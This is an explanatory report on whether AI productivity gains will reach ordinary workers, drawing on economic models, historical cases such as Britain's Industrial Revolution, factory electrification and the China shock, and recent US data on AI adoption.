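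*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* describes the main reason to expect that AI might not follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Highly capable systems could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. Earlier technologies could not do this. For example, people had to redesign factories to get the full benefit of the dynamo.

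This is a good argument against some of the barriers, since an AI system might well work out a firm's unwritten procedures or rebuild the firm's software for its own use. The argument is weaker against barriers that exist because people want them, such as liability rules, clinical trials and planning permits. Opposition can also slow the changes down. An AEI article quotes an economist who expects owners and workers to try to block advances that would make their equipment or skills worthless. That would allow more time for adjustment but delay the gains for everyone else.

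Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it automates AI research. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests. But models are already helping to build their successors, and the argument depends on AI research not becoming automated, so this trend deserves close watching.

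### If competition is missing

The price route depends on competition, and Aghion's warning about large technology firms suggests there may not be enough of it. There has been plenty among AI developers. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told Fortune that fierce rivalry had driven prices towards zero for end users. He thinks the value of AI comes from how the rest of the economy uses it. An extra $29 a sale also gives other firms a strong reason to enter the market, so the first firm's advantage may not last unless something keeps them out.

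In some markets the law keeps new providers out. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) examines American legal services, where it is illegal for anyone without a licence to apply legal knowledge to a particular person's case. More than 70% of people sued over a debt lose because they never respond, even though responding is not complicated. A non-profit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help them fill in New York's form. It won a court ruling that this was lawful, but an appeals court overturned it. The same law could apply to a chatbot that gave this help.

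Rules about who may own a law firm also keep prices up. In a 2017 survey that Curl and colleagues cite, clients paid lawyers an average of $260 an hour, but small-firm lawyers effectively earned $25 to $40 because they spent most of their day finding clients, doing administrative work and chasing payment. A large company could spread the cost of this work over many lawyers and might charge $30 to $50 an hour, but most states do not let outside investors own law firms. Repealing or loosening these rules would cost the government very little, though lawyers would probably object.

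Competition does not always help buyers either. Suppose a legal brief used to cost each side in a lawsuit $100 and now costs $70. If both sides respond by filing two briefs instead of one, each pays $140, the judge has four to read, and neither side is any closer to winning. Curl and colleagues think something like this happened when documents went digital. Searching became easier, but lawyers also asked for and handed over far more material, and among Fortune 200 companies the average annual cost of large lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. They caution that evidence about what caused the increase is limited. Wills and other work without an opponent should escape the problem, so AI may reduce their cost much more than the cost of lawsuits.

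## The argument that bargaining power and ownership decide who gains

Lower prices help people as buyers, but most households live mainly on their pay. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that workers share in productivity gains only if the technology raises what an extra worker adds to output and workers have enough power to claim part of the increase. Many economists have instead assumed that pay follows productivity more or less automatically, at least in the long run, a belief Acemoglu and Johnson call the "productivity bandwagon".

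### What an extra worker adds

Suppose a warehouse has 100 packers who ship 10,000 parcels a day, and one more packer would add about 100. The owner installs robots, keeps ten of the packers to tend them, and ships 12,000 parcels a day. Output per worker has risen from 100 parcels to 1,200, but an eleventh worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to raise pay to attract one, especially with 90 former packers looking for work.

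Average productivity is output per worker, and marginal productivity is the output that one more worker adds. Employers consider marginal productivity when they decide how many people to hire and what wages to offer. In the most common textbook model of an economy, the two always rise in proportion, which helps explain why the bandwagon seems natural. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that this isn't guaranteed in general, and that automation makes the two diverge.

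Acemoglu and Johnson's main example is the British cotton industry. From the 1770s, spinning machines put hand spinners out of work, but they also made yarn so cheap that weavers, who still worked by hand, had more business than ever. Many former spinners became weavers. David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By then, factory owners were replacing the weavers with power looms, and few other trades were growing fast enough to hire them. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' plight probably persuaded him, though there is no conclusive written evidence.

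Bargaining power affects wages even when an extra worker becomes more valuable. Suppose a technician is worth $40 an hour to a firm and could earn $20 elsewhere, so any wage in between benefits both sides. New software then raises the technician's value to $50. Technicians who can bargain for half the gap between their value to the firm and their outside wage see their pay rise from $30 to $35. If they can get only a tenth of the gap, their pay rises from $22 to $23, and the firm keeps $9 of the extra $10. The weavers had little bargaining power, since fewer than one British man in ten could vote before 1832 and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively.

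Technology can also shift bargaining power. A firm that cannot see how hard its staff work has a reason to pay them well, so that they fear losing their jobs. Software that records every call and keystroke weakens that reason.

### The task model

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, turned the argument about automation into a model that underlies much of the research on AI and pay. It treats the economy as a list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or loading a van, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. When machines take over a task, the people who did it lose that work, which is called the displacement effect. Cheaper production also lets customers buy more, so firms need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do, which is called the productivity effect. The technology may also create new tasks for people.

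In the simplest case, each task receives the same fixed share of spending, so labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 70% of tasks and output per worker is 1, so average pay is 0.7. If AI cuts people's share of tasks to 60%, output per worker must rise by 16.7% to keep average pay at 0.7, because 0.6 × 1.167 = 0.7. A 3% rise would leave pay about 12% lower, and a 30% rise would leave it about 11% higher. If new tasks for people brought their share back up to 65%, the required rise would fall to 7.7%.

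In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation hurts workers most when it costs only slightly less than they do. The machine still takes over all of their work, but it saves too little to raise demand for other workers much. They call this "so-so" automation. Acemoglu estimates that AI will have a small effect on productivity, but in this model a small effect doesn't protect the people whose tasks AI takes over.

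The assumption of fixed spending shares may be too pessimistic. If the remaining human tasks are weak links, meaning that customers cannot easily do without them, their share of spending grows as everything else gets cheaper, which supports labour's share of income.

### Direction rather than speed

In this model, two technologies that arrive equally fast can have opposite effects on pay, so Acemoglu and Johnson worry most about which kind of AI companies build. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) compares two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 in the United States. One uses cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through every repair. The other suggests tests to a trained mechanic, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. Both could make maintenance cheaper, but the first makes the mechanic's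 qualification nearly worthless.

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five groups: those that automate tasks, make workers more productive, improve existing machines, let novices do experts' work, or create new tasks. They think only creating new tasks is clearly good for workers. Even a tool that makes people faster can eliminate jobs if customers do not want much more of the product, as with funerals.

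Acemoglu and colleagues expect the market to produce too little AI that extends human expertise, because firms see more profit in replacing that expertise and many AI researchers treat machines that exceed all human abilities as the field's highest goal. But they also think helpful tools are easier to build. A stethoscope is useful without being perfect, while a machine that replaces the doctor has to be nearly flawless. That advantage shrinks as AI systems become more reliable.

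The economist Joshua Gans shares their wish for more equal outcomes, but wrote that after reading the paper he still did not know what pro-worker AI was. A reviewer of Acemoglu and Johnson's earlier book, *Power and Progress*, on the economics blog Noahpinion was also unconvinced that anyone needs to steer innovation away from automation. The cotton industry gives these critics some support. An official who wanted to discourage automation in 1775 would have stopped the spinning machines, and so prevented the weavers' best years.

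### When AI can replace labour in general

In the task model, people do the work that machines cannot. A stronger version of the argument supposes that machines will eventually be able to do all of it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post, reproduces the abstract of a paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that describes a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, there is always work for people and wages may rise forever, but wages collapse if AI comes to do every task that people can do.

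Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that pay in such an economy would be limited by the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. If $15 of computing power can do an hour of bookkeeping, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than $15 an hour. Pay stays above zero because computing power is still scarce and the bookkeeper frees some of it for other uses, but pay stops growing with the economy.

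Suppose a country's workers can together do as much work as 10 units of computing power. When the country also has 10 units of computing power, workers receive half of all income. When it has 90 units they receive 10%, and when it has 990 they receive 1%. Output is then 50 times as large as at the start, but the workers' pay has not changed.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before such AI existed. He reasons that any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so competitive firms would have to offer them at least that much to leave it. The argument fails if the zone needs land or electricity that data centres are also bidding for. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AI to help expand the supply of both. His conclusion is about total pay, so some workers could still lose a great deal. When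 AI learns a worker's last protected task, the premium for that scarce skill vanishes. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

If pay stops growing, ownership of capital decides who benefits. Suppose ten families each earn 6 in wages, and capital earns another 40. AI then doubles total income from 100 to 200 while wages stay the same. If one family owns all the capital, its income rises from 46 to 146 and the other nine still have 6 each. If the ten families own the capital equally, each goes from 10 to 20. The labour share falls from 60% to 30% in both cases.

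### How quickly capital can grow

AI's owners can take the gains even if AI does not replace all labour. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030, without estimating how likely each is. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published it.

In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which raises GDP by 32% compared with an economy without AI. The labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, workers as a group receive almost exactly what they would have without AI, and the whole increase goes to the owners of capital. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in other occupations are about a third higher.

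The result depends heavily on how much more capital people supply when it earns more, which nobody has measured. In the table, a response of 1 means the stock of capital grows by 1% when the rent on it rises by 1%. Korinek and colleagues use 3 in their main results. Except for the labour share, the figures compare the extreme scenario in 2030 with an economy without AI.

| Response of capital | GDP | Average wage | Labour share |
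|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21% | −9% | 41% |
| 3 | +32% | +10% | 45% |
| 6 | +37% | +18% | 47% |
| Unlimited | +43% | +30% | 49% |

If anyone can build more machines at the usual cost, owners cannot charge more for them, and competition passes the saving on to workers. But if chips and data centres are hard to build, owners can charge more, and workers compete with machines for a limited supply of equipment. In standard models, the supply of capital becomes unlimited in the long run, so the whole gain goes to workers through a higher average wage, even though labour's share of income is lower.

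This is a problem for the claim that speed matters less than direction. The same automation could lower pay if it happened in four years but raise it if it happened in forty, because the slower pace would give the stock of capital time to catch up.

### Winners and losers among workers

Workers as well as owners can gain at other workers' expense. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), Jackson and Kanik model an economy in which people build the AI. Some workers, such as machine learning engineers, can either build AI or work alongside it. Others, such as doctors and teachers, use AI but do not build it. A third group, such as customer service staff and routine coders, does work that AI can do instead.

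Firms will not pay customer service staff more than AI costs for the same work, so their pay falls as AI gets more productive and its price drops. Engineers' pay rises faster than total output, because the AI industry and other employers compete for them. Doctors' and teachers' pay rises in line with output.

Jackson and Kanik illustrate this with three groups of equal size that start on equal pay. If replaceable workers can also find jobs in the AI industry, the model's formulas imply that during the transition output grows by 10%, engineers' pay rises by 65%, doctors' and teachers' pay rises by 10%, and replaceable workers' pay falls by about 45%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Replaceable workers' pay starts to rise again once AI has fully displaced them from their old work, but it keeps falling if the AI industry has no jobs for them.

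During the transition, the ratio of engineers' pay to replaceable workers' pay depends only on how AI is made and how productive it is. Retraining a clerk as an engineer therefore helps the clerk but doesn't narrow the pay gap for the workers who remain replaceable. Because nobody in this version of the model earns income from capital, spreading ownership would not help the workers who lose. Jackson and Kanik propose taxing the workers who gain and compensating those who lose.

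AI may narrow pay gaps in other ways by helping novices most, as it did among the customer-support workers Brookings describes. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, Leigh (2026), an economist and Australian politician, cites an experiment with nearly 1,200 adults in which AI removed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated people on a business problem. Leigh thinks wages could become more equal while total income becomes less equal, because automation raises the return on wealth and wealthier households own most of it.

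### Who controls chips, cloud and models

Capital earns the most when it is scarce, and a few companies control much of what AI runs on. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) explains how control of one layer of the AI industry helps a company in the next. A company with a global cloud business can reserve scarce chips for itself, spread the cost of training a model over many products and offer start-ups credits that tie them to its platform. It can also put its own model into software that millions of people already use. Start-ups can still invent new applications, but they often rent infrastructure from a company that competes with them.

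In the past, firms mostly bought their own machines. A factory that owned an electric motor kept the savings, at least until rivals bought one too. A law firm that rents its AI pays for every use, and Leigh warns that a handful of model providers could become "toll roads" across the economy. If AI cuts the cost of a case by $30 and the provider charges $25, only $5 is left for the firm's clients, lawyers and owners to share, however fiercely law firms compete.

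Owners may also live far from the people whose work AI takes over. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI use, that most leading model companies are American or Chinese and that many countries have to rent computing power from abroad. If an AI system replaces a call centre in Manila, much of the profit may go to shareholders in California.

Marciniak mentions several developments that weaken this concentration: smaller models, falling running costs and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented computers. These make it harder to charge a high price for the model itself, although somebody still has to supply the chips and data centres. A law firm with several good models to choose from would probably pay much less than $25.

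In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopoly AI provider charges more than competing providers would, so firms adopt AI more slowly. Replaceable workers lose less pay as a result, though the economy also produces less.

### Could scarce human work keep wages high?

Some economists doubt that the labour share would collapse even if machines could do everything. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Imas of the University of Chicago expects spending to move to a "relational sector" of things people value because a human is involved. In one of his experiments, people were willing to pay about twice as much for an identical good after learning that some randomly chosen people would not be allowed to buy it. In another, the premium shrank sharply when AI had helped make the product, because buyers assumed that anyone could make more of it.

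Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) states the objection precisely before arguing against it. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, but extra machine-made goods soon add almost nothing. With one unit of each, 9% of spending in a competitive market would go to human services. With five units of machine-made goods and still one of human services, the share is 52%. With ten it is 99%, so nearly all income goes to human work because it is the only thing that has stayed scarce.

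The essay then gives several reasons to expect otherwise. Land, patented products and natural beaches may also stay scarce. People may never have enough of some things that machines could supply, such as extra years of healthy life. Rivals such as armies also spend to outdo one another, so more supply does not satisfy them.

Human services also take up the customer's time, which stays scarce however rich people become. Going to a play means giving up other entertainment that evening, and if the other entertainment gets good enough, many people would skip the play even if the ticket were free. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of the American economy today, but Imas's relational sector is much broader, since many people would also like a human teacher or nurse.

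Restrepo similarly argues that a therapist may keep clients who prefer a person, but enough computing power would make an AI therapist good enough to win them over. The cost of that computing power limits what the human can charge. On this account, people could go on working in hospitality, performance and care, but their pay would not grow as fast as the economy.

Even a high labour share would not guarantee good pay for most people, because the human work that stays valuable could be that of a few famous performers. The income would spread much more widely if the relational sector were made up of nurses, teachers and baristas instead.

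## How long past technologies took to raise ordinary incomes

All three views rely on historical cases: the delayed accident laws Ogburn described, the factories that took decades to electrify, and the hand-loom weavers whom power looms ruined. How well these cases support the views depends on dates and measurements, some of which historians still dispute, especially for Britain between 1780 and 1840.

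### Engels' pause

In the 1840s Friedrich Engels described English cities where output grew rapidly while workers stayed poor. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

Allen explains both periods with one mechanism. New machines raised the demand for capital, which included houses and streets for the growing towns as well as mills. Each new job needed a roughly fixed amount of equipment and housing, so firms could not economise much on capital. Workers saved almost nothing, so new investment came from profits and rents, and capital stayed scarce for decades. The return on capital rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. High profits then paid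 for more investment until the capital stock caught up, and wages began to rise with output.

Allen's model has no trade unions or votes, so if he is right, the pause could end without any shift in bargaining power. That would be a problem for Acemoglu and Johnson's account. His mechanism is close to the one in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, where owners gain most when capital grows slowly. The mechanism might work faster today because an AI company can borrow from savers all over the world, which a Lancashire mill owner mostly could not do. Easier borrowing would not help much if the shortage is of chips or electricity.

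The model's results depend on the figures used. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer estimates of national output and found that output per worker rose 38% between 1780 and 1840. Wage estimates vary much more. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, object that earlier historians calculated annual income by multiplying a daily wage by an assumed 250 working days. They instead used 6,800 payments to workers hired by the year and added an estimate for board and lodging. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, estimates an even larger rise in wages.

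| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Change |
|---|---|
| Output per worker (Allen) | +46% |
| Output per worker (newer estimates) | +38% |
| Real earnings, series quoted by Allen | +12% |
| Real earnings, with Allen's own cost-of-living index | +18% |
| Real earnings, Humphries and Weisdorf | +35% |
| Real earnings, Clark | +46.5% |

Depending on the series, real earnings rose by anything from a quarter as much as output per worker to rather more. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher ones. Humphries and Weisdorf measure annual income, so their figures also reflect a longer working year, which they think grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 in the Industrial Revolution. A labourer who earns more by giving up days off gains less than one who earns the same extra money through higher daily pay.

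Crafts's main objection is to adjusting wages for the cost of living. He keeps Allen's money wages but adjusts them for the price of what Britain produced. On that basis wages rose by 39.8% between 1770 and 1840, close to the 43.9% rise in output per worker. Adjusted for the cost of living, they rose by only 27.1%. The two wage figures differ because manufactures such as cotton cloth got much cheaper and workers' food did not. If the price of cloth halves while the weekly wage and the price of bread stay the same, the mill owner has to sell twice as many yards to pay the wage, but the worker can't buy any more bread.

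Crafts therefore finds no fall in the labour share. He puts it at 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860, whereas Allen's estimates fall to 44%. Profits took a larger share of income, but at the expense of landowners rather than workers.

The pause may also have had causes largely unrelated to machines. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) blames politicians for wars and grain tariffs that made food expensive. Population growth also roughly tripled, to 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts estimates that growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier times, so a 12% rise over those fifty years was a good result. In *Considering the Counterfactual*, Crafts and Mills simulate the economy and find that these population shocks were largely responsible for the slow wage growth. Steam can hardly have had much effect yet, since Britain had only about 165,000 horsepower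 of steam engines in 1830, and their effect on productivity peaked between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after Watt's patent.

Some workers were still ruined. The number of hand-loom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 in 1850. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, but was back to 75 pence by 1830.

*Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from the pro-technology think tank ITIF, is right that many historians reject the claim that wages froze for fifty years, and it cites research finding large gains after 1820. But even in Crafts's own table, real earnings rose by less than 5% between 1790 and 1830, while output per worker rose by about 20%. Someone who started work in 1790 would have been old or, more likely, dead by the time the larger gains came. The dispute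 is mostly about whether machines caused earnings to lag behind output.

### Electricity, and the broad gains that came later

Factories adopted electricity faster than they had adopted steam, but it still took decades. Devine (1983) found that steam engines supplied around 80% of the power driving American factory machinery around 1900. Electric motors supplied about 78% by 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

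David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay in factories' switch to electricity to old plants that still worked. Suppose a steam mill costs $10 per bolt of cloth to run, while a new electric mill would cost $7 per bolt to run and $5 per bolt to build. Anyone building a new mill would choose electricity, but an owner who has already paid for a steam mill will keep it until it wears out.

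Many owners who did buy motors used them to turn the same long shafts and belts as before. The large gains came in the 1920s, when firms put a separate motor on each machine. Without heavy shafts overhead, factories could be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could change its layout without stopping the others. Electricity had also become much cheaper, partly because regional utilities had moved from town to state regulation and could build larger networks.

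For about three decades before 1919, productivity in American manufacturing, counting both labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

Pay rose too, but electricity was probably not the main reason. Hourly industrial wages, adjusted for inflation, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright link this to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged over a million people a year until the First World War and which Congress then restricted. Employers who had to pay more for labour became more selective in hiring and kept their workers longer, which suited the new factories.

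This was not yet broad prosperity. Tax records that the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez compiled show the top tenth's share of American income rising through the 1920s. Gains became widely shared after the Second World War. According to the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the labour movement, productivity rose by 97% between 1948 and 1973, and typical workers' hourly pay and benefits rose by 91%.

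Economists have several explanations for this. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) stresses new tasks, which created jobs for engineers, telephone operators and machine technicians. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz stress schooling, which increased the supply of educated workers faster than employers' demand for them grew and so kept down the pay premium for education. Frank Levy and Peter Temin stress institutions such as strong unions, the minimum wage and steep taxes on high incomes.

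The timing counts against a purely technological explanation. Goldin and Robert Margo found that pay gaps narrowed abruptly in the 1940s, when the government controlled wages and war factories wanted less-educated workers. By then, most factory machinery had been electric for over a decade. But the gaps stayed narrow long after the controls ended, so wartime rules cannot fully explain the narrowing either. Any ranking I gave of the three explanations would be a guess, because we can't observe the 1950s without unions.

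### American pay since 1973

After 1973, US productivity grew faster than typical pay. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause?* (2019) notes that stagnant typical wages, high profits and rising inequality describe recent decades in the United States as well as early industrial Britain. The size of the gap between productivity and pay depends heavily on which measures are used.

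*Productivity and Pay* (2017), by Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, compares growth in output per hour with growth in workers' pay. Between 1973 and 2016, output per hour rose by about 75%, while the hourly pay and benefits of the median worker, the one in the middle of the pay distribution, rose by about 11% after inflation. If median pay had kept up with output per hour, it would have been 58% higher in 2016.

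Most of that gap arose because average pay grew faster than median pay. The average includes surgeons, bankers and chief executives, whose pay grew much faster. Stansbury and Summers calculate that if the ratio of average to median pay had stayed at its 1973 level, the median worker would have earned about 33% more. Keeping the labour share at its 1973 level would have added only 4% to 8%. By subtraction, the remaining 10% to 14% comes mostly from the consumer prices used to adjust pay rising faster than the prices used to adjust output.

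Crafts's point about cloth and bread applies here too. Output prices are the right measure for asking whether employers pay workers in line with what they produce, and consumer prices for asking whether workers live better. Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, used output prices and average pay for 1970 to 2006 and found almost no gap, with productivity growing by 1.9% a year and pay by 1.7%. That result is correct, but it doesn't show that the median worker's living standard kept pace with productivity. Some of the gap between consumer and output prices may also come from errors in measuring inflation. The consumer price index tends to rise faster than the broader index the Federal Reserve prefers, and using the Fed's preferred index makes typical pay look somewhat better.

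If most of the gap is between high earners and everyone else, the comparison with Allen's Britain is weaker, because there the gains went to profits. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) goes further, estimating that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that lowered the share also raised output. The proof assumes competitive markets. It also concerns wages in general, so it does not show which workers got the increase.

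Stansbury and Summers also tested whether productivity and pay still move together by comparing years of faster and slower productivity growth, allowing for unemployment. An extra percentage point of productivity growth went with an extra 0.7 to 1 point of growth in median pay, and an extra 0.4 to 0.7 points in the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers.

Pay can respond strongly to productivity growth even as the gap between the two widens. If pay always grows one point more slowly than productivity, it grows by 2% when productivity grows by 3%, and not at all when productivity grows by 1%. Faster productivity growth then raises pay growth point for point, while something else holds pay back every year. Stansbury and Summers found little sign that inequality widened more in periods of faster productivity growth, which is evidence against blaming technology alone. They estimate that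 if productivity had kept growing after 1973 at its earlier pace, typical pay would have been about 41% higher, a larger gain than undoing the rise in inequality would have brought. This supports Strain's case for fast growth, as long as pay still responds this way at growth rates the United States has not had since 1973.

### The China shock

National averages can hide places that never recover. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from about 2% in 1991 to nearly 19% in 2013, and American towns that made furniture, clothing or toys suddenly faced much cheaper competitors. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured the effect by comparing 722 local labour markets, some with industries that competed with Chinese imports and some without. To separate China's rise from changes in American demand, they used Chinese exports to other rich countries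 to predict which places would be hit.

"The China Syndrome", a 2013 paper by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, attributes about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. A later paper by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues put the total loss, including jobs at suppliers and local shops, at 2 to 2.4 million between 1999 and 2011, a small share of a workforce of around 150 million.

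Most laid-off workers did not move to other industries or other towns, although textbook models predict that they will. Wages and employment in the affected places stayed low for at least a decade. Government payments made up little of the loss. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, annual wage income fell by about $550 per adult, while government payments rose by about $58 per resident.

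*Places versus People* (2025), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two co-authors, followed individual workers up to 2019. Total employment in the affected places more than recovered after 2010, but the new jobs were largely in lower-paid services such as health care, shops and hotels, and they went mainly to young people and immigrants. Few former factory workers moved into these jobs, which is not visible in the total employment figures.

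Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that areas with many graduates gained enough service jobs to offset the losses in manufacturing, while other areas did not. Consumers everywhere also got cheaper goods. AI differs from trade in that an American firm that adopts it may keep in the country jobs and profits that a Chinese competitor would have taken. But the workers face much the same problem, because they have a skill and a house in a place that no longer needs the skill.

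RFBerlin's *From Steam Power to Artificial Intelligence* reports that regions that adopted steam early had higher wages and better-educated workers in the long run.

### Why some societies adapted and others stalled

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often blocked labour-saving machines because they feared unrest, and that Britain industrialised first partly because its government sided with mill owners. Britain adapted in the sense that its economy grew, but it did so by overriding the workers who were losing out. Frey told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that the benefits of the factory system took about seventy years to reach the broader population, which fits Allen's figures better than Crafts's.

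Frey's later book, *How Progress Ends* (2025), distinguishes discovering a technology from spreading it. Discovery needs many independent people trying different approaches, since nobody can tell beforehand which will work. Spreading a proven method benefits from scale and coordination, which large firms and strong states are good at. On this account, a society stalls when it enters a new phase but keeps the arrangements that suited the last one. The Soviet Union, for example, copied mass production successfully and then fell behind in computing.

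He thinks something similar may have weakened the computer revolution. It gave people access to most of the world's stored knowledge on their phones, but produced only about a decade of faster productivity growth, mostly in the United States. He attributes this to institutions. Scientists whose careers depend on publishing used the new tools to take on more projects instead of deeper ones, and fewer new firms started up even though cloud computing had made starting one much cheaper.

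Frey worries most about large companies using AI to cut the cost of what they already do. He says that if people had only automated existing work since 1800, they would have cheap textiles and productive farms but no aeroplanes, antibiotics or computers. He wants rules that do not favour incumbents, and says Europe's data protection law hurt young firms while large ones made up the cost by gaining market share. His complaint differs from Weyl and colleagues', because an institution can be up to date and still keep newcomers out.

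Frey expects democracies to correct themselves faster than Britain did in 1800, when few people could vote. His example is the United States after the 1870s, when public anger at monopolies and corruption led to a professional civil service and then to antitrust law. Even that took several decades. The theory is also harder to apply to the present than to the past, because it is hard to know which phase a technology is in until that phase is over.

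### What the past can tell us about a faster technology

Steam took nearly a century to have its full effect on productivity, and factory electricity took about four decades. Computers took perhaps half as long as electricity, and the IMF article calls their productivity gains unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early impact of steam. These cases suggest that societies have got better at using new technologies, though three are too few to establish a trend.

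David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, explains why the gains from new technologies have always been slow to arrive. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he stresses changes in organisation, laws and habits, which typically take "decades, rather than years". He also warns that success is not guaranteed, because firms spend heavily on approaches that turn out to be dead ends. AI needs less new workplace equipment than the dynamo did, since most firms can use it through computers they already own, but it still needs changes in organisation, laws and habits.

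The Economist cites work by the economist Robert Gordon, who found that since 1300 income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown by more than about 2.5% a year for long. Countries that grew faster were catching up with a richer one. The magazine concludes that mass unemployment from AI would be unprecedented. The 5% or 6% productivity growth that Strain hopes for would also be unprecedented in a leading economy, so the historical record is as much a reason to doubt the optimists.

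At the speeds seen so far, the national pace of change has been a poor predictor of harm. US growth reached 2.5% a year in the middle of the twentieth century, and workers at times switched industries and occupations at more than twice today's rate, yet the gains were broadly shared. The China shock was far smaller nationally but did lasting damage because it hit particular places where workers had few alternatives nearby. AI-exposed work is spread more widely than furniture-making was. A laid-off clerk in a large city has more employers to try than a furniture worker in a small town, but moving to another city won't help much if clerical jobs are disappearing there too.

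## How fast AI is reaching firms and output

How much time institutions have depends on how quickly firms and workers take up AI and how much they change when they do. Weyl, Evans and White think there is little time, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades. Brookings separates how many firms and workers use AI from how deeply it changes their work, which matters more for jobs and output.

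### Firms that use AI at all

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses on whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. The share jumped to about 18%, although firms had not suddenly changed what they did. A plumbing company that used a chatbot only to write job adverts would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

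Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. At that pace, half of American businesses would use AI by late 2029, though adoption rarely grows at a steady rate.

Large companies are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six recent surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50.

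Small movements in these figures can mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show the share of large companies using AI falling from about 14% to about 12%. Under the new wording, that share rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October, so the fall was probably noise or a brief pause. Because of a presidential order, the Bureau has asked businesses since 19 October whether they use "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. Some owners may well answer differently, so the series may soon be hard to interpret again.

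### How deeply workers use it

The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that the share of American workers who use generative AI (chatbots and other systems that produce text, code or images) for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. The researchers also asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupations they did, and which ones AI regularly helped with.

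In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But at least half of the people doing a task used AI for it in fewer than 3% of tasks, and no task passed 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everybody uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job. This looks more like individuals finding their own uses than like firms redesigning work. If law firms had rebuilt contract review around AI, nearly everyone who reviews contracts would use it for that.

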